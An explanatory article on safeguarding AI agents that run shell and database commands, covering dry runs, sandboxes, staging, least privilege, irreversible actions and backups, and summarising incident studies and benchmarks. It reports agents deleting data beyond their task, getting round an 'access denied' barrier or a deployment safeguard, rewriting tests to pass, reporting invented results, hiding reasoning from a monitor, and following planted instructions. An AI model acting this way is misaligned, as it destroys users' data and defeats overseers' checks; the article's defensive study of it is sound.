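# Testing AI-generated commands before they run on production systems

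## What are production, staging, sandboxes and dry runs?

Production is the usual name for the live systems and data that real users depend on, such as the web server that takes a shop's orders and the database that stores them. A wrong command there does its damage immediately, so administrators have long tried risky commands somewhere safer first or limited the harm they can do. A dry run is a mode in which a tool reports what it would do and is meant to change nothing. Staging is a separate copy of a system, built to resemble production, where people try changes first. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes and networks a command can reach. A separate account is an identity with its own, usually narrower, permissions. All four are older than today's AI models, which now write commands and, in many setups, run them without anyone reading them first.

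### Why one line of text can delete a disk

A system administrator keeps an organisation's computers working. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Network and Computer Systems Administrators* lists upgrades, repairs, adding users and assigning their permissions among the duties. It counts about 331,500 such jobs in the US in 2024. O*NET's *Network and Computer Systems Administrators*, from a US database of occupations, adds the routine tasks of reviewing logs, checking that backups have finished and controlling access.

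Much of this work goes through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Whether a command lists files or erases them, it runs if the operating system finds that the account has permission.

The lines are short because the tools work on whole trees of files at once. `rm -rf /tmp/junk` removes one scratch directory. If a stray space follows the first slash, the line names two targets, one of which is `/`, the top of the entire file system. GNU's *Treating / specially*, from the project behind the standard Linux versions of these tools, warns that this slip may remove every file on the machine if the user has the privileges. GNU's `rm` now normally refuses to act on `/`, but the commands that change the ownership and permissions of files do not refuse by default. GNU considers them arguably more dangerous there, since they work faster and reach more files before an alert user can interrupt.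 `rm` also has no recycle bin, and GNU's *rm(1)* says only that somebody with enough expertise or time might recover some of the contents.

In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, the command `DROP DATABASE shop` removes the database's entries from the catalogue and deletes the directory that holds its data. PostgreSQL's *DROP DATABASE* warns that this cannot be undone. Only the database's owner may run the command, and it fails while anyone else is connected, unless the user adds the word `FORCE`. According to PostgreSQL, it also cannot run inside a transaction block, so users can't cancel it with a transaction, the ordinary way to make several changes and then cancel them together.

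### The loop in which an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. It can write `rm` but can't run it. A harness, the program around the model, executes the model's commands and may block them or ask for approval. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that a model that "uses a tool" only proposes a tool call, which something else has to carry out. Together, the model and harness form an agent, in which the model issues commands through tools, reads the results and continues until it considers its task done.

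*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle of OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message with no further call. One user request can set off hundreds of calls.

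Suppose a shop's web server is nearly out of disk space, and its owner tells an agent to remove old log files, the running records that server software keeps of what it does. The model proposes a command that measures the disk. The harness runs it, and the output shows the disk 96% full. The model proposes a second command to find the largest directories, and `/var/log/shop` comes out on top. Then it proposes a deletion:

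`find /var/log/shop -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete`

The `find` tool searches the directory and deletes files whose names end in `.log` and that have not been modified in more than 30 days. The model checks the disk again, finds free space and reports that it has finished.

Now move one word:

`find /var/log/shop -delete -name '*.log' -mtime +30`

`find` works through the line from left to right, so it now deletes before checking either condition. GNU's *Cleaning Up* uses the same mistake as its example of a command that "almost certainly does not do what the user intended", because `find` will attempt to delete everything at or below the starting point. The shop loses today's logs, anything else stored in the directory, and the directory itself.

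The loop may not reveal this. The `-delete` option stops `find` from printing file names, as it does by default, so the right command and the wrong one both return nothing to the model if they run without errors. The next disk measurement even looks better after the wrong command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) calls this an information gap, in which neither the user nor the agent can reliably determine what a command does to the files. The paper bases this on 290 public reports of agents misusing files, which show that such errors happen but not how often.

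### Pasting a command and delegating it

A person who pastes a chatbot's command into a terminal is doing the harness's job by hand. They choose the server, the account and the moment, and can read the command before running it. That check is a weak safeguard, because someone who needs to ask for a command may not know enough to spot the misplaced `-delete`. Still, there is a pause before every command, and the person sees the output and may notice something odd.

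With an agent, the pause exists only if the harness provides one. Zhong and colleagues point out that the agent's commands run with the user's privileges, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* likewise says that its agent can run any command the user could. That can include commands on other machines. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, lists remote sessions over SSH, the standard way to log in to a distant server, among the things a terminal supports natively. If a developer's laptop holds a key to the production server, an agent on that laptop may be able to reach production with a single command, although nobody decided to give it access.

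Most products offer settings in between. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks before file edits and shell commands. In plan mode, the model explores and proposes a plan without editing the source files. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build harnesses, also describes designs that let the agent act and show a person the results before committing them, and designs that stop for a person only at a risk signal such as an irreversible operation. For the log files, a later review is useful only if something has preserved them until then.

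### The log files under each measure

Replacing `-delete` with `-print` turns a `find` command into a dry run that lists the files without deleting them. GNU recommends this test before any actual removal. With the faulty word order, the list includes everything in the directory, even today's logs, and anyone who looks at it will see that something is wrong. The list doesn't show whether the shop's accountant still needs the logs from last spring. The dry run also tests only the exact command that was previewed. If the agent previews the correct order and then retypes the command with `-delete` at the front, nobody has tested the command that runs.

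A test run that lists files instead of deleting them can mislead even if the rest of the `find` command is unchanged. `-delete` makes `find` process a directory's contents before the directory itself, which disables `-prune`, the option for skipping a directory. GNU therefore advises users to add `-depth`, which sets the same order, to the test run. An agent may also see less of the list than a person would. In the system that Xu and colleagues describe, the model sets a limit on the length of each command's output, and long results come back with the middle missing.

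Other tools have a built-in dry run, though these modes vary in how much they check. The logrotate tool automates the rotation, compression and removal of log files, according to *logrotate(8)*, and Ubuntu's version of the manual page describes a debug mode that makes no changes to the logs. This debug mode doesn't help an agent that writes its own `find` command.

In a sandbox, the deletion really happens. If the sandbox contains a copy of the log directory, the faulty command deletes the copy and leaves the originals untouched. This is a good test, but it doesn't free any space on the server. To do that, the agent needs write access to the live directory, and if the sandbox allows it, the faulty command empties that directory just as it would without a sandbox. The order database elsewhere on the server survives, provided the sandbox excludes it. Zhong and colleagues make the general point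 that a sandbox cannot prevent misuse of the files accessible inside it. Some sandboxes also cover less than their users may assume. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

Running the faulty command on a staging server with the same software and directory layout as production reveals consequences that a list of files cannot show. The log directory is gone, and the shop's software may fail at its next restart because it has nowhere to write. But if somebody rebuilt the staging server last week, it holds no logs older than seven days, so neither the correct command nor one with `+20` typed in place of `+30` deletes anything. Both commands pass the test, but in production the second one removes ten days of logs that the owner meant to keep.

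An account that can delete files only in `/var/log/shop` protects against a different mistake. If the model writes `/var/lib/shop`, where the shop might keep its data, the command fails with a permission error and deletes no data. The misplaced `-delete` would still remove every log, because the account is allowed to delete logs. Administrators call this principle least privilege, which means giving each identity only the permissions its task needs. Similarly, PostgreSQL's ownership rule prevents an agent connected as an ordinary user from dropping a database that user does not own. On a larger scale, a company can give its agents their own cloud account, with credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to a system) that do not give access to production.

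| Measure | Does the command really execute? | On what data? | With whose permissions? | What can still be damaged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | No, the tool reports what it would do | Usually the live data, for reading only | Usually those of the account that will run the real command | Nothing, if the mode works as intended |
| Sandbox | Yes | Whatever the operator puts inside, copies or live files | The user's, minus what the sandbox blocks | Live files that are writable inside it, and any remote system it can reach |
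| Staging | Yes | A copy, or invented data | Ideally those of an account that exists only in staging | The staging copy, and production too if staging holds a production credential |
| Separate account | Yes | Whatever the account can reach, often live data | The account's own | Everything the account may change |

### Testing and containment

Testing checks whether a command is wrong, while containment limits the harm if it is. People often confuse the two, partly because the word "sandbox" is used for both. A sandbox that holds copies is a place to test, but one that holds live files is a limit on an agent that is already doing the real work. Zhou and colleagues credit sandboxing with restricting what an agent can modify and with making failures easier to diagnose. Both claims are fair, but a sandbox set up for one purpose does not necessarily serve the other. "It ran fine in the sandbox"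 may mean that somebody ran the command on a realistic copy and compared the results with what they wanted, or only that nothing outside the sandbox broke, which is no evidence that the command is right.

A dry run tests a command but doesn't restrict what the command can do when it is later run for real. A restricted account serves almost entirely to limit the damage a command can do, since it reveals mistakes only through an occasional permission error. Staging is for testing, and it protects production only as long as nothing in staging can log in to production.

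A command's blast radius is everything it could damage if it were wrong. Testing doesn't reduce the blast radius and may miss an error, while containment reduces it without showing whether the command is right, so there is reason to use both. Bui similarly argues that one safety mechanism is insufficient for an agent that can run arbitrary shell commands, though this is a designer's judgement and not a measurement. The shop's owner could preview the list of files and then have the agent run that exact line, with only `-print` changed back to `-delete`, from an account that can access only logs. The logs would still be at risk, and only a copy stored where the account cannot reach it would protect them.

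## How do AI-generated commands go wrong, and how often?

With the misplaced `-delete`, the agent attempted the right action but wrote the command incorrectly. Public complaints suggest that agents more often write a command that works as intended, but the intended action is wrong.

### What users complain about

The 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They concern 13 agent products, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.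 They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

The model was a cause in 168 reports. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap. In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user wanted archived or renamed, or by rewriting a test so that a faulty program would pass. In 50 it attempted the right task but did more than it was asked, as when an agent told to delete only the files it had created deleted all of the project's code. Incorrect tool use, which includes the `-delete` mistake, was a cause in 27.

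In 56 reports the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. Usually it still had the instruction and ignored it (38 reports). In 28 reports the instruction had disappeared. A model can take in a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness condenses the older part of the conversation and may drop a rule such as "always quote paths". A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one it no longer receives. Typing a safety limit at the start of a session is therefore an unreliable way to enforce it. Another cause, found in 21 reports, was an attacker's instructions hidden in material that the agent read.

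Zhong and colleagues also count the failure to stop a bad command as a cause. By that standard, the harness contributed to the incidents in 218 reports and the user's review to those in 105. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools but not the shell, so an agent that could not delete a file through the built-in tool could run `rm` instead. In 52, a filter checked the text of commands but failed to detect what they would do. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave the user little way to tell what the command would do.

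### A file named `~`

One of the tool errors turned on a single character. An agent tried to delete a file whose name was `~` and deleted the user's home directory. Files and directories with this name can appear by accident, for instance when a program takes the path `~/backup` literally and creates a directory called `~`. In a listing, the name looks like any other. But the shell reads a line before the tool does, and it replaces an unquoted `~` at the start of a word with the path of the user's home directory. Suppose the model writes:

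`rm -rf ~`

In `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaces the tilde with a path such as `/home/anna` before `rm` runs, so `rm` deletes everything below that path. `rm -rf './~'` would have deleted only the stray file, because the shell would have left the tilde unchanged. GNU `rm` refuses to delete `/`, but that safeguard doesn't cover a home directory, and the account has permission to delete its own files. Even a person who reads the command first may approve it, since it contains the exact name the agent was supposed to delete.

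Zhong and colleagues examined the consequences of the 207 incidents and attacks. Each percentage excludes reports that lacked the relevant information. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project directory to system files, the user's own documents or secrets such as passwords. The agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68%, recognised the damage and apologised in 21%, and reported something false, such as invented test results, in 11%. In 40% of cases, users could not recover some or all of what they had lost. Recovery took real effort in 29% and was easy in 31%, often through Git, which most programmers use to record versions of their files.

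### From complaints to rates

These percentages describe reported errors, not the chance that a command goes wrong. A developer who restores a file with one Git command has little reason to post about it, so permanent loss is probably much rarer among all errors than among the reported ones. Other errors go unreported because nobody has noticed them. This partly explains why 83% of users in the study saw the harm immediately, since an owner who doesn't know that a directory is missing can't report it. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor don't show which is more dangerous without data on how much people used each product.

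Logs of ordinary work come closer to measuring how often agents go wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and a second pass removed claims that the log did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

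In 90.50% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. In 8.44%, or about one episode for every 15 sessions, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Damage that was hard to reverse occurred 11 times (0.07% of episodes, or roughly once per 1,900 sessions). One agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work, and another finalised a software release without confirmation.

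Permanent loss makes up 40% of the cases collected from complaints and well under 1% of those collected from logs, because people are more likely to complain about disasters, while logs also capture less serious cases. The log figure has its own weaknesses, most of which make it look too reassuring. Tang and colleagues count only what a developer objected to in the conversation. The model's severity labels matched the experts' in just 64% of a test sample, and with 11 cases, a handful of wrong labels would change the result noticeably. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, and their projects were on GitHub, where earlier versions of the code are usually available. A live customer database may be harder to restore. Some disasters may also be missing from the logs, because one of the two logging tools stores its records inside the project, so a session that wiped out the project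 might have left nothing to collect.

Administrative work resembles the sessions that developers ran from a command line more than those they ran in a code editor. An agent broke an explicit constraint in almost half of the command-line episodes (49.49%), compared with 32.26% of the editor episodes. When there was damage, it reached external systems in 7.82% of command-line cases and 1.60% of editor cases.

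Malformed commands, wrong paths and similar slips make up only 2.87% of all episodes. Among slips with a recorded outcome, the agent fixed about a fifth unprompted, compared with 3% of episodes overall. Tang and colleagues attribute this difference to the shell, which tends to return an error message when a command is broken. A well-formed command that targets the wrong directory produces no such message.

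The rate of misalignment per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken constraints and false reports of success made up a growing share of the remaining cases.

### When the instruction is vague

Logs can't show what the agent would have done if the user had been clearer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called UnderSpecBench, which consists of 69 families of routine tasks from DevOps (developing and operating software), such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. The 2026 loss of the company PocketOS's production database was one of the accidents that prompted the work.

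Each task comes in 32 wordings, which makes 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary along three axes: how clearly the user states the action (four levels), how exactly the user names the object (four levels), and whether the operation affects a contained system or a shared production one (two levels). The files, tools and correct action stay the same across a task's wordings, so any difference in behaviour comes from the words. The agents worked in isolated containers with confirmation disabled. After each run, a program compared the environment with its earlier state and recorded whether the agent had touched the wrong object or done more than the task needed.

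Agents violated at least one of these boundaries in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives this figure simply as a share of runs, but the body shows that it excludes the many runs in which the agent stopped or asked a question. As a share of all runs, violations range from 27.0% to 46.3%.

Which agent looks safest depends on whether violations are counted as a share of all runs or only of the runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4, running in the open-source harness OpenCode, acted in 83% of runs and overstepped in 46.3% of all runs, the worst result of the five combinations of model and harness. Yet among the runs in which it acted, its violation rate of about 56% ties for the lowest. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini, running in the company's own harness, acted in only about half of its runs but had the highest violation rate when it did act. The share of all runs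 is probably more useful to someone choosing an agent to run unattended, because asking a question does no damage. The absolute level of either rate means little, because only one wording in 32 is fully explicit.

How the wording changed the outcome is more informative. The table covers runs in which the agent acted, pooled over all five combinations.

| What changed in the prompt | Correct and nothing more | Wrong object | More than the task needed |
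|---|---|---|---|
| Object: from an exact name to the vaguest reference | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Action: from fully stated to the vaguest wording | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Setting: from contained to shared production | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Suppose the shop's owner writes "tidy up `/var/log/shop/2024`". The verb is vague, but the instruction names one directory, and the agent can look inside to work out what tidying might mean. In "delete the old log directory", the verb is clear, but if three directories fit the description, the instruction doesn't specify which one to delete. According to Ji and colleagues, agents in this situation inferred a plausible target from what they found nearby and acted on it. Ji and colleagues consider naming the exact resource the easiest precaution for a user, but even with an exact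 name, agents did more than necessary in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted.

Agents acted almost as often when the system appeared to be in production (64.0% of runs) as when it appeared contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target leaves the agent an obvious question to ask (which of these three?), whereas signs of production indicate danger without leaving any particular fact missing. They also point out that this factor had only two levels, which made the test weaker. Part of the similarity is harmless, since an exact and legitimate order is still legitimate in production. Ideally, agents would ask more often when the order is vague and the system is live, but the pooled figures show little sign of this.

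The kind of system made a larger difference. Agents exceeded the scope in 14.4–37.6% of runs on tasks such as managing issues, code or build files, compared with 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure settings. A wrong change to a routing rule or an alert policy affects everything that shares it, whereas wrongly deleting a branch affects only that branch. These results are worrying for server administration, which consists largely of managing such shared settings.

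How often an agent asked for clarification depended on the harness as well as the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 10.5% in OpenCode, possibly because OpenAI's harness makes asking an explicit option. Two of the three models in the study are their makers' smaller models, so the percentages may not apply to stronger ones.

### When a reasonable request meets a dangerous setting

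Precise instructions don't remove every hazard. *SABER* (Hu, Tang et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in sandboxed copies of software projects and judged them by their actions. In 289 tasks, someone has planted malicious instructions in the project's files or in a tool's output. Another 186 involve no attacker, but the ordinary request can be fulfilled in a safe way or a risky one, such as resetting a whole database when a small targeted change would do. In the remaining 241, the request sounds reasonable, but something in the project, perhaps a note in a README file, shows that carrying it out directly would be unsafe.

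Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of harmful runs, at 54.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 84.7%. Averaged over the models, the rate was 68.3% with no attacker, which is the relevant figure for honest error. Planted instructions raised it only slightly, to 70.1%.

The tasks with warnings in the project had the worst result, at 82.5%. This is consistent with UnderSpecBench, where production cues also seldom changed what the agent did. In 9.0% of its harmful runs, Opus 4.6 stopped for safety reasons only after the harm had happened.

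Hu and colleagues chose tasks in which harm was possible and detectable, so 68.3% is not the share of everyday requests that end in harm. A run counts as harmful if a rule matches one of its commands or a change in the workspace, or if a language model acting as judge finds harm that the rules missed. The judge can't overturn a violation found by the rules. The rate also excludes runs in which the model failed without doing harm, or refused although a safe way existed. Excluding these runs keeps a model from looking safer just because it failed or refused needlessly, but it also raises the percentage. Opus 4.6 did harm in about 47% of all its runs.

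### Why the same benchmark gives 20% and 80%

A few months later, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) compared approval systems for agents on 682 of the SABER tasks. In the baseline, an agent based on GLM-5.3-Flash ran every command without approval. It did harm in 19.7% of tasks, a far lower rate than any in the original study.

Wu and colleagues corrected the scoring rules after finding false alarms in them. The original rules could count a search for the text `scp` as running `scp`, a program that copies files to other machines. They could also treat `crontab -l`, which only lists scheduled jobs, as installing one, and count a script as run when the agent had only written it to a file. In one task they penalised the agent for resetting a local database that the user had asked it to reset. Filters that guess a command's effect from its text make the same kinds of errors. The same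 agent scores 22.9% under the original rules, so the false alarms account for only about 3 percentage points.

DeepSeek-V3.2 is more useful for explaining the gap because both studies tested it. Hu and colleagues report a harm rate of 79.6%, while Wu and colleagues report 52.7%. Part of the difference comes from which runs were counted. In the original study, 13.8% of this model's runs fell into the excluded category, and including them lowers the rate from 79.6% to about 69%. The remaining difference of about 16 points reflects the corrected rules, the slightly smaller set of tasks and any other differences between the set-ups. The published figures aren't detailed enough to separate these effects.

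Harm rates also vary by model. Under identical conditions in the later study, DeepSeek-V3.2 did harm in 52.7% of tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash in 19.7%, a 33-point gap that no scoring rule explains. The low figure is therefore not just an artefact of lenient marking, but the two papers together do not prove that agents became three times safer within a few months.

A harm rate like this depends on the model, the tasks, the scoring rule and the denominator. Changing the last three changed one model's rate by 27 points, more than the gap between most of the models in the original study. Rankings within a single study hold up better. When Hu and colleagues repeated 100 tasks in three harnesses, the order of the models stayed much the same, with rank correlations between 0.825 and 0.890. An operator can reasonably use such results to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often the chosen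 model will destroy a database.

### More recent models

Most of the models in these benchmarks have successors, and the companies' own tests show large improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, describes tests in realistic workplace applications such as email and project management. The tasks are deliberately hard, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but each has a safe solution. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0.0%. With OpenAI's default policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rate was 0.0% for both models.

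These zeros come from one set of tests, in which the agents used browsers and office applications more than a shell. A failure that scored zero there could still happen. Astra, for example, caused no service disruption without the confirmation policy but disrupted a service in 0.3% of cases with it, a difference more likely due to chance than to the policy. OpenAI also reported 74.7% fewer unintended outcomes for Astra than for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in an evaluation of this kind. Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

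Another OpenAI test, similar to SABER's warnings, checks whether a model respects a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off the surrounding safeguards. Even so, 19% is high when the message is so clear.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Each model wrote a new final turn, and another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, defined as behaviour a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 73 tasks for Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%). This category includes deleting cloud data without approval, but also actions that destroy nothing, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. In one flagged case, the user wanted an emergency change deployed from an unreviewed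 branch. A safeguard in the deployment script allowed only the main branch, so Astra edited the script to permit an exception and tried to deploy.

The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Missed misbehaviour could therefore explain some of the improvement. In 9.6% of tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but the drop in serious flags was about as large when OpenAI left those tasks out. If the 0.063% rate is accurate, the risk from a single request is small, but a company whose agents handle 10,000 such requests a day would still see about six serious flags in that time.

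## Which actions cannot be undone?

The damage from a serious error depends largely on whether the operator can reverse it. Suppose an agent runs `rm -rf /var/log/shop` when the operator wanted to delete only the old logs. If the server saved a snapshot (a state of a disk, container or database that the operator can restore later) five minutes earlier, the operator can restore the directory and lose only five minutes of logs. Without a snapshot or any other copy, the logs are permanently lost. An action is irreversible if the operator has no way to reverse its effects at the time. This depends on the state of the system, so the operator can't tell from the command's text alone.

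### Four classes of action

| Class | Administrative examples | How the operator recovers | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undone by an inverse command | Stopping a web server, renaming a file | Starting it again, renaming it back | Orders missed while the server was down |
| Restored from a saved copy | Deleting a directory, overwriting a configuration file | Copying the earlier version back | A gap between the copy and the error |
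| Only compensated for | Charging a customer twice, starting 50 cloud servers by mistake | Refunding the charge, shutting the servers down | Fees, and an annoyed customer |
| Final | Leaking a secret, sending a message, destroying an encryption key that has no copy | Nothing restores the earlier state | All of it |

The same command can be harder to undo in some situations than in others. `mv orders.csv old.csv` renames a file, and swapping the two names reverses it. But if a file called `old.csv` already existed, `mv` normally replaces it without asking, and reversing the rename does not recover the replaced file. Changing the permissions of 10,000 files can be undone only if somebody recorded the old permissions.

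Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested inverse commands on Git and on SQLite, a small database system. In Git, a "soft reset" withdraws the latest commit (a saved version of the project) and leaves the files alone. This worked in the ordinary case. If a merge was in progress, the reset restored the files but lost Git's record of the pending merge. If a colleague had made another commit in the meantime, the reset withdrew the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. In SQLite, dropping a newly created table also erased a row that someone had since added, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi chose their 16 scenarios to test particular claims about undo, so the results are weak evidence of how common such exceptions are.

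Compensation is an older idea from database research. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces its classes of agent actions to the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga splits a long job into short transactions and pairs each with a second transaction that makes up for its effects if the job later fails.

Sources disagree on which actions are compensable and which are final. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, counts a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. How much a correction helps depends largely on the message's content. It repairs most of the harm from a wrong delivery date, but not from an attached customer list. Similarly, changing a leaked password stops further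 use of it but does not retrieve what a stranger has already copied.

Deleting an encryption key may make even a good backup of the data useless. A snapshot of an encrypted disk contains the same unreadable data as the disk, so the operator needs a copy of the key.

### What snapshots, soft delete, versions and transactions cover

Restoring a snapshot can undo a deletion, but it also returns everything else the snapshot covers to an earlier state, including the parts that were fine. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a file that was edited by an agent and then edited again. Restoring the whole file from the saved copy erased the later edit in all eight trials. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person.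 Undoing changes is harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's actions may then require coordination with the others.

Soft delete marks data as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a fixed period, after which the deletion is final. It works well for errors that someone notices quickly. Railway, the cloud host that PocketOS used, now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware. Soft delete does not protect against a command that sets every price in the shop to zero, because that command overwrites data without deleting any.

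Versioned storage keeps the earlier version whenever a command changes or deletes a file, so either action can be undone. However, an account with permission to delete old versions can remove them permanently. Git is also versioned storage, but it keeps only what somebody has committed, and only inside the project's directory.

A user can cancel a database transaction only before it commits, and an agent may never get that chance. The SQLite tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested committed each update before returning a result, so a later `ROLLBACK` could not undo it.

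Database systems also disagree about changes to the schema, which is the structure of tables and columns. Take this line:

`BEGIN; ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN notes; ROLLBACK;`

If a transaction drops a column and is then rolled back, PostgreSQL restores the column and its contents. MySQL automatically commits the open transaction when it reaches `ALTER TABLE`, so the column is already gone when `ROLLBACK` runs. An agent that tests dropping a column this way would therefore lose data in MySQL but not in PostgreSQL. Even in PostgreSQL, `DROP DATABASE` cannot be rolled back.

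All four mechanisms act on data that the operator controls, so none of them can recall an email or a payment. Software for agents offers little help either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and reversal of external effects in even fewer.

### Six hours of lost data at GitLab

Backups are the last resort when the other mechanisms fail. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how little they may save. Engineers at GitLab, which hosts software projects, were repairing the standby copy of their main database. One of them meant to empty the standby's data directory but ran the command on the main server. The engineer stopped it a second or two after noticing, but about 300 GB had already been deleted. No AI was involved, but an agent with the same access could have made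 the same mistake.

The engineers then found that their daily backups did not exist. The backup program was built for PostgreSQL 9.2 but the database ran version 9.6, so the program had been stopping with an error. The receiving mail server rejected the program's warning emails. GitLab had not switched on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough. The engineers could not restore the data from the standby either, because they had wiped it during the repair.

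The best remaining copy was a snapshot that an engineer had taken by hand at 17:20 for a test in staging. GitLab lost everything that users had written to the database in the following 6 hours and 10 minutes, including at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored it elsewhere, and the company used it to recreate bare entries for the missing projects. Copying the old database back took about 18 hours on slow disks.

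GitLab lost about 810 projects for each hour between the manual snapshot and the error. Without that snapshot, it would have had to use the automatic one from 01:00, losing 22.5 hours of changes and, at the same rate, about 18,000 projects. With the hourly snapshots that GitLab introduced afterwards, it would have lost at most about 810. An operator loses whatever changed between the last usable copy and the error. Hourly copies, if they work, limit the loss to one hour of changes at most and half an hour on average.

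More data can be lost when an error is discovered late. Railway keeps daily backups of a database volume for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If an agent deletes a table and nobody notices for ten days, every remaining daily backup dates from after the deletion. The owner has to restore a weekly backup, which may be up to seven days older than the deletion.

GitLab concluded that nobody had tested its backups because nobody was responsible for them. Its later recovery policy, *Disaster Recovery of GitLab.com*, describes an automatic process that restores a random snapshot of GitLab's code storage to a new disk and checks it for recent commits.

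### When the backups disappear too

A single command can delete both data and its working backups. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev (2026) describes an agent that was removing duplicate cloud resources with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes infrastructure according to a "state file" listing what exists. The agent had replaced the current state file with an older one that described a live course platform, so its `terraform destroy` command deleted the platform's production database and the automated snapshots Grigorev was relying on.

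According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, Railway stored PocketOS's backups in the same volume as its data, so deleting the volume removed both. The newest copy PocketOS had left was three months old.

Neither company could undo the deletion itself, but both eventually got their data back because their suppliers could recover copies. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that was invisible in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Before that, Grigorev had to consider that the data might be gone permanently. Railway recovered the PocketOS data as well. It makes sense to classify an action by what the operator can restore, since a supplier may not have a spare copy next time.

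Grigorev has since added backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a script builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. The same test would have exposed GitLab's missing files on the first night. But counting rows won't reveal that an agent has corrupted the data in them, and any backup made after such an error will contain it.

### From undo for operators to undo for agents

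Restoring the 17:20 snapshot could not recover the changes GitLab's users made that evening. Brown and Patterson (2003) had addressed this kind of loss fourteen years earlier in *Undo for Operators*. They cited studies attributing roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to human operators, and built an undo system for people who run an email server.

The system uses a program between the users and the server to record each request, such as delivering or deleting a message. After an error, the operator rewinds the disk to an earlier snapshot, repairs the fault and replays the recorded requests. If a badly configured spam filter has thrown away a day's mail, the replay sends that mail through the corrected filter. The log holds users' requests rather than the server's actions, because replaying a faulty server's actions would repeat the damage.

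Replaying requests can contradict what people have already seen. The corrected filter might remove a message that somebody read yesterday, so Brown and Patterson's system puts a note in the mailbox to explain the change, a form of compensation. When the system rejects mail, it tells the sender at once that delivery has failed and that it will try again, but it typically waits four hours before sending the definitive rejection. An operator who corrects the configuration in that time can still deliver the message.

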